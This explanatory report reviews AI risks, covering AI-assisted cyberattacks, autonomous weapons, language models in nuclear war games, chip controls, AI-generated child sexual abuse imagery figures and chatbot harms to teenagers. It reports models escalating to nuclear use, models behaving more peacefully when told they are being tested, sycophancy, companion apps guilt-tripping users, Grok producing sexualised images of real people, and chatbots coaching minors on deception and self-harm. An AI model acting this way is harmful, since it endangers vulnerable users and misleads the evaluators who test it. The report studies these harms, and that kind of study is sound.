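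Hackers had attacked a different target, an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that a person familiar with the incident confirmed the breach, although it was unclear who the hackers were or what they had taken. The breach caused no disruption visible to the public, and the failures the public had noticed were apparently accidents.

It is harder still to tell whether a hacker used AI. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign because the group had sent its requests through the company's servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have had those records. The victims would have found mostly standard hacking tools, though the speed of the attack might have revealed the use of AI. Counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably miss many of them.

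### Damage so far

The best-documented harm is the theft of data in the 2025 campaign. Other intrusions have followed, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cited reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the threat.

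There seems to be no reliable total for the losses. Part of the damage would have happened without AI, since governments spied on each other's computers long before 2025. Efforts to prevent attacks also caused disruption, including the hundreds of websites taken offline in October.

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone or cut off power or water. An attack on that scale, such as the poisoning of Washington's water that Blumenthal asked about in 2023, would require the attacker to take control of physical equipment and keep control while operators tried to shut it down or run it by hand. Zero Energy simulated a company's office network with nobody defending it, so the models' success there is not evidence that they could carry out such an attack.

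## Military use of AI and rivalry between states

Some national-security worries in 2023 were about how governments themselves would use AI. Armies might let machines choose whom to kill, or leaders might go to war on a machine's advice. Many people also expected the United States and China to race to build the best models, but they disagreed about whether that was a reason to hurry or to slow down.

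### Weapons that choose their own targets

In January 2023, four months before Senator Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits them but requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't define what level of judgment is appropriate or require anyone to approve each strike.

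Armies want autonomous weapons partly because a drone that picks its own targets can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. Opponents worry that nobody would be accountable for the civilians such a drone killed, and that thousands of drones could repeat the same mistake before anyone noticed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that in a few conflicts armies have already used drones that can strike independently, though not widely.

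Governments had been discussing rules on machines that kill without human control for more than a decade when they met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit such killing. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any one country could block a deal. On 21 November the governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

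The US military is reorganising around drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not pass.

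The command's name suggests more autonomy than its stated mission, which is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. Unmanned weapons aren't necessarily autonomous, because a person can choose their targets remotely. The command will make it easier to field autonomous weapons in large numbers, but the plans leave open how much human control those weapons will have.

### Nuclear launch decisions

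In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It did not pass in that Congress. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

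These promises do not cover advice from AI. A leader with a few minutes to respond to a warning might rely on a language model's assessment or choose from options it drew up. The leader would still make the decision, but the model would have influenced it. The Pentagon was already testing language models for military planning in July 2023.

### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test of how models behave in a crisis. In each game, one language model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. Most escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive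 was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, a kind of model companies do not normally release.

Simple instructions can reduce this escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the experiment with a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their aims. Equally short instructions might also make a model escalate more.

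In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately and simultaneously chose an action, so they could bluff. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it always reached the tactical nuclear level and won three-quarters of its matches against them.

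Some of these results are less alarming than they look. The 95% includes any game that reached a certain height on the ladder, where threatening an all-out nuclear attack ranks above a tactical strike, so a game could count as nuclear use when a side had only threatened it. All-out war happened three times, but models chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 reached it because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the experiment, made this its main criticism, although three wars are too few to support the odds in its title.

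The game also encouraged aggression. It rewarded winning, and in one scenario the instructions told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted this line to explain why it had to press its advantage. Payne acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and did not suggest letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They put 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

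The two results are closer than they appear, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The two sides in Payne's games made about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

**1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47%**

So repeated choices alone could produce nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each side responded to the other's threats and from the pressure to win.

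Inconsistency may be as serious a fault in an adviser as aggression. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer on all five runs to only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias.

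Tests may also make models look more peaceful than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score went down, and the models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. The hint was unusually blunt and the scenarios were only a few lines long, but a ministry that tests a model before buying it should not assume that the model will behave the same way afterwards.

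### What simulated wars say about real ones

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, objected that war games between language models provide evidence about the models but hardly any about how people would fight a nuclear war. Military planners use war games to study human judgement under pressure, but these games have no human players. Panda and Reddie were not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these books and public statements, but not from the private meetings where officials express doubts.

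They are right about human command. But anyone deciding whether to let a model advise a general needs to know how the model behaves, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the players were not human. Even if models learned their aggression from books, they could pass it on to the people they advise.

One war game, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with 107 national security experts. Jensen and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts and that the models' answers shift when the scenario changes. However, the game had no nuclear options, and the models it tested are now old.

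None of these experiments tested whether an official would follow a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues feared that people would come to rely on such advice and approve a model's proposals with little thought. But an experienced officer might equally ignore a model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and talks the next. An experiment could give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, which would measure the added risk much more directly than another game between models.

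### Chips and stolen models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and of equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia then designed versions for China that fell just inside the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too.

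The United States later loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits under that change.

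Both sides of the argument about these controls can point to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 its V3 model rivalled leading American models, though DeepSeek had trained it on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. Doubters concluded that the controls had failed. Supporters could reply that the chips were legal when Nvidia made them, and that DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo, not money, as his company's main problem. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

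A government could avoid most of the cost of training a model by stealing a finished one. A model's weights are only files, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into data centres. A thief could also remove the safety training, as users of open-weight models can.

The best-documented theft involved technology for training models, not a model itself. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights, although such a theft could go unnoticed because copying the weights leaves the original files in place.

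Rivals can also copy some, though not all, of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better security for the weights does not prevent distillation.

### The argument from rivalry with China

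People who oppose slowing down AI development often point to China. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. The country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will not.
3. The American lead is small enough for a slowdown to use it up.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

The conclusion is that the United States should not slow down on its own. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, called the people who argue this way "warriors". They accepted that some had genuine security concerns but noted that others stood to profit. Financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make its premises false. Schneier and Sanders also rejected the first premise, because AI research is international and "no one country will win a monopoly".

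The opposing argument is that the race itself is dangerous:

1. Making a powerful system safe takes time and money that a developer could spend on making it more capable.
2. A developer that fears a rival will overtake it spends less on safety.
3. A disaster such as loss of control would harm both countries, whichever one built the system.

On this view, each country's attempt to protect itself makes both countries less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of an AI race in 2013. In their model, the danger grows when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to one another, and when they know how far along their rivals are.

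Both arguments can be right. Racing makes sense for a country only if:

**increase in chance of leading × cost of losing the lead > increase in chance of disaster × cost of disaster**

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that racing raises a country's chance of leading from 50% to 80% and the chance of disaster from 2% to 5%. The first increase is ten times the second, so racing is worthwhile only if the disaster would be less than ten times as bad as falling behind. Two people who accept these odds can still disagree about whether to race if one thinks AI could cause human extinction and the other expects only accidents that countries can recover from.

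The current gap between American and Chinese models supports the third premise of the argument against slowing down. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that gap is typical and Chinese developers had kept up their pace, a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 would have ended the American lead, though a pause of a few weeks would not have. But hacking is only one ability, and in April Anthropic had already announced a model nearly as strong as Mythos 5, so the true gap may be longer.

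The same evidence weakens the other premises. China has stayed within months of the United States despite four years of chip controls, so a lead may not give either country a lasting advantage, unless AI begins to speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. If Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models, they would probably slow down when the Americans did, though perhaps not as much.

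The second premise also assumes that the two governments cannot agree to slow down together. They have reached modest agreements. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A joint limit on training would be much harder, because each side would need to check that the other was complying. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were being used for.

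## AI-generated sexual images of children

People were already using AI to make sexual images of children while governments were still debating what it might do in a war. Police and charities call all such imagery child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or AI-generated. The harm takes fewer steps than most of the others critics named in 2023, some of which depend on winning over voters or succeeding in a laboratory. Offenders need an image generator that will make the picture, and the damage begins when other people see it or someone uses it to threaten the child.

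### The warnings of 2023

On 5 September 2023 the attorneys general of 54 US states and territories asked Congress to study how people use AI to exploit children and to propose laws against it, according to their national association, NAAG (2023). StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to study AI's role in exploiting children* reports that they praised the government's existing work on AI but complained that it concentrated on national security and education while children's safety fell "through the cracks". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Congress to Study and Respond to Harmful Effects* (2023) lists the kinds of image that worried them, including fakes of real children who had not been physically abused, new images of real victims of abuse, and images of children who do not exist.

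The best evidence from 2023 came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds sexual images of children online and has them taken down. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) covers one forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, examined the other 11,108, and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

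About 15% of the AI images on the forum were criminal, so the larger totals are not counts of abuse images. Offenders gathered on the forum, so it is not representative of the rest of the internet. In its ordinary work in 2023, the IWF acted on only 51 reports of AI-generated material. But the study did establish that offenders were making and sharing many of these images, and that the most convincing ones could fool trained analysts.

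The IWF published the study about a week before the Bletchley summit and contrasted AI-generated sexual images of children with hypothetical dangers such as superintelligence. Its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, told reporters, "This is happening right now and it needs to be addressed right now" (Euronews, 2023).

### Abuse images in training data

In December 2023 researchers found photographs of real abuse in the data used to train some popular image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not legally search for abuse images by eye, so his team used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection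 centre checked the matches. The team found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

The true number is uncertain. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he guessed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the true number might be two to five times what he had found. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it at once and issued a cleaned version the following August. It had removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, which LAION (2024) called a strict upper bound. That bound covers only images that child-protection groups already knew about, and the figure falls within Thiel's range.

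It is also unclear how much these images contributed to what the generators can do. A generator that has learned from both legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so removing every abuse image from its training data would not necessarily make it safe. Thiel thought the abuse images probably still had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but he told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the finished models.

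Many of those models were open-weight, and users had modified them to produce sexual content. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that one of the generators Thiel had identified stayed on a public hosting site until late August 2024, eight months after his report.

### "Nudify" apps and classmates

Modifying a model takes some skill, but almost anyone can use a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In September 2023 parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, told police that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating in two WhatsApp groups. The Olive Press (2024) reported that there were 20 girls, most aged 12 to 15, and that several needed psychological treatment. The pictures came from schoolmates, who had taken the girls' faces from social media. A juvenile court gave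 15 of the schoolmates a year's probation, and Spain's data protection agency later fined those responsible, its first penalty of this kind, according to OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025).

In October 2023 girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had made similar images of them. Thiel knew of at least five school cases from the last few months of that year. In a larger case in Pennsylvania, two 14-year-old boys used yearbooks, social media and video calls to make about 350 images of at least 59 girls. Fortune (2026) reported that the boys received probation in March 2026, after dozens of victims described in court how the images had affected them.

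AI's contribution is easier to see in these cases than in elections or cyberattacks. People could fake nude photographs with editing software long before 2023, but few 14-year-olds had the skill or patience to make hundreds of them. AI therefore increased both the number of attempts and the chance of success. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models add considerable risk in this area.

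Showing that a picture is fake does not help much either, because the girl in it still has to face classmates who have seen it. Some children also fear images that have not yet spread. In Britain, under-18s can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* found that 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may not have been made with AI.

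Strangers use fake sexual images to blackmail children, a form of sextortion. Offenders used to need a real picture from the child. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, has seen cases in which a child refused to send one and the offender made a fake instead. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records that at least three dozen American teenage boys have taken their own lives after financial sextortion, but does not attribute the deaths to AI.

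### Grok, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

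CCDH also produced a higher estimate that covered men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the number it counted as sexualised, from which the total follows:

**12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million**

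About 23,000 of the 3 million images appeared to show children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate must rest on about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction, and errors in judging age could make it less accurate still. CCDH also counted some pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, and the figure should not be compared with the IWF's counts of criminal images. Even a much lower number would be extraordinary for one mainstream service over 11 days.

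Earlier concern was mostly about open-weight models, because nobody can monitor how people use them. Grok was a hosted model, so its developer, xAI, could have blocked the requests from the start. Hosting makes a model safer only if the company running it uses that control. xAI limited the image feature to paying users on 9 January, and Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reported that further restrictions followed after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful". Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. X restricted the feature again on 14 January, but Grok's separate app reportedly continued to generate images that undressed people.

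### The trend in the IWF's figures

The IWF's counts of realistic AI-generated material have risen steeply, though less steadily than its announcements suggest. It received 193 reports containing such material in 2024 and 491 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counted 8,029 images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law.

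IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reported that the 2025 total was 14% higher than the previous year's. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,586, while videos rose from almost none to thousands.

*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reported that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The pace in 2026 was about 80% higher than in 2024, which is still a fast increase.

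AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The real share is probably higher. Analysts sometimes recognise an AI image only because they know the victim's face from older photographs, so they presumably mistake some others for real photographs. The IWF also cannot see images in encrypted chats or on offenders' computers.

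### Why the American figures mislead

US law requires American technology companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of AI-related reports at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports were not about newly made images, so the 300-fold increase in reports over two years does not show a similar increase in new images.

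| AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon, from scanning training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies, from scanning training data | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file, with no written request included | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
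| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

Amazon had been checking the data it collected to train its models against lists of known abuse images, so its reports concerned possible photographs of real children that were already on the internet. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn attributed the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that companies ticked for anything from an old photograph in training data to a new fake. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of its reports probably involved no abuse material.

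By then the error had spread widely. In September, NCMEC (2025) had announced that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and newspapers described a flood of AI-generated images. But Amazon had filed about 380,000 reports in that period, and it said that none concerned AI-generated material. A company that checks its training data can therefore look far worse in these statistics than one that doesn't.

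Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That is hard to accept without qualification given NCMEC's later breakdown, which shows some 182,000 reports in 2025 involving people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. In four-fifths of these, however, a user gave an AI tool an existing abuse file and the report included no written request, so the user's intent is difficult to know. Only about 7,000 reports, or one in 200 of the headline total, clearly involved someone making or possessing AI-generated material.

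The figures can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos among the files companies sent them, but the companies had labelled only about 11,000 of these as AI-generated.

### Images without a photographed child

Hardly anyone denies that this harm exists, whereas the harms to elections and from biological weapons are disputed. People disagree about how serious it is when no child was photographed. Some offenders on the forum the IWF studied called AI images ethical for this reason. The US Supreme Court accepted a more respectable version of the argument in 2002, when it struck down a ban on computer-made images partly because making them need not involve any victim.

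That argument covers only images of invented children, and many AI images show real ones. Offenders use ordinary pictures of children they know or of famous children, and they use photographs of past abuse to make new images of the same victims. In 2025, the IWF found paid services offering generators clearly based on known victims. Strangers can therefore keep producing new images of a survivor years after the abuse ended. NCMEC counted more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

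The case is less straightforward for invented children. The IWF argued in 2023 that viewing abuse material can lead people to abuse a child, and cited a survey in which 37% of respondents said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing it. But the survey could not show that viewing caused the contact, since people already inclined to abuse children may be more likely to do both. Its questions were also about abuse material in general, not AI-generated images specifically. There is also no good evidence that artificial images draw offenders away from real ones.

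Realistic images of invented children can still harm real children by misleading the police. Investigators may spend weeks trying to rescue a child who does not exist, which delays help for real victims. Offenders have also begun to exploit the "liar's dividend" by claiming that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated.

### The load on investigators

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) feared that AI-generated images would overwhelm the people who look for victims. The main defence is a shared list of digital fingerprints, which lets computers recognise a known image without anyone viewing it again. A newly generated image is not on the list, so a person has to look at it first.

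Judging by the IWF's own figures, classifying these images still seems manageable. Its analysts spent 87.5 hours on the 11,108 images from the forum, or about 28 seconds each. At that speed, one person could classify the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 in about 50 hours. Working out whether the child is real, and where that child is, takes far longer, and that work grows as the fakes become more realistic.

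The best-documented overload so far came from a preventive effort, Amazon's scanning of AI training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Pfefferkorn calculated that reports from Amazon's AI division rose from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. NCMEC could do nothing with them because Amazon did not supply the files or say where it had found them. Amazon replied that scanning training data could not provide the same detail as its consumer services, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC has since reported significant improvements in what Amazon and xAI send it.

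## Chatbots in the lives of children and teenagers

A chatbot can also harm a child even when no offender is involved. Most of the concern is about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika are built for this, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way.

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. The dispute is over whether the conversations worsen vulnerable young people's problems or whether young people who are already struggling are more likely to seek them out.

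### How a conversation can go wrong

Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a teenager who writes that nobody cares about them, when the teenager needs someone to question that idea.

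Chatbots are also available all night, and some are designed to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. A chatbot that stays in character during role-play may treat a real crisis as part of the story.

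Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and after hundreds of messages this can make it follow its safety training less reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A safety test made up of single questions would not detect this problem.

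### Snapchat's My AI

Snapchat's My AI, launched in February 2023, coached a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl in deceiving her parents. The tester was an adult from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, and Gary Marcus described the exchange to the Senate that May. In another test, My AI explained how a child could cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. According to Fast Company Middle East, it also advised a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, though it noted that the activities might be illegal.

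On 21 March Bennet (2023), a Democratic senator from Colorado, described some of these tests in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. He asked what protections they had for younger users, whether they had assessed the possible harms before release, and how many staff worked on the problem. In May he told Axios (2023) that the replies ran "the gamut" and that some companies were still thinking the issue through. By then, Dazed reported, Snap had added safeguards to My AI, including an age filter.

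No child took part in these tests, so they show what My AI would write, not whether it harmed anyone. But the problem they identified lasted. More than two years later, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. They classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The researchers chose questions likely to produce dangerous answers, so the share in ordinary conversations would be far lower. But ChatGPT often gave a warning and then the dangerous advice, which suggests that its safeguards detected the danger but didn't block the advice.

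### Garcia and Raine

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenage boys changed the debate more than any test did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer had taken his own life that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, according to Dawn, and that the company had offered such chatbots to children without adequate safeguards.

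Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

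Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages but no one had stepped in. OpenAI replied in November that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it.

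Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in another, particularly over months of use. A history of suicidal thoughts also does not settle whether the chatbot was a cause, since people with such a history are the most likely to be affected by a dangerous reply.

The Raine case is still in court. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases, including this one, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the cases concern adults.

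What the families must prove depends on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas a family suing over a service generally has to prove that the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. In either case, the families must show that ChatGPT helped cause the harm.

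On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, sued OpenAI separately, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled parents, without proving what caused any particular death.

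### How many young people confide in chatbots

The most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. The report counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions when teenagers used them that way, and excluded tools that only answer questions.

That figure is hard to reconcile with a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers a few months later. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reported that 64% of them had used a chatbot of any kind. The first survey covered a narrower category but produced a higher figure, so many teenagers in it were probably counting ordinary chatbot use. The questions about what teenagers do with chatbots are more useful.

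| Survey | Ages | Use of AI | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Any use of an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Companions for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Any use of a chatbot | 64% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
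| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Any use of a chatbot | 67% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |

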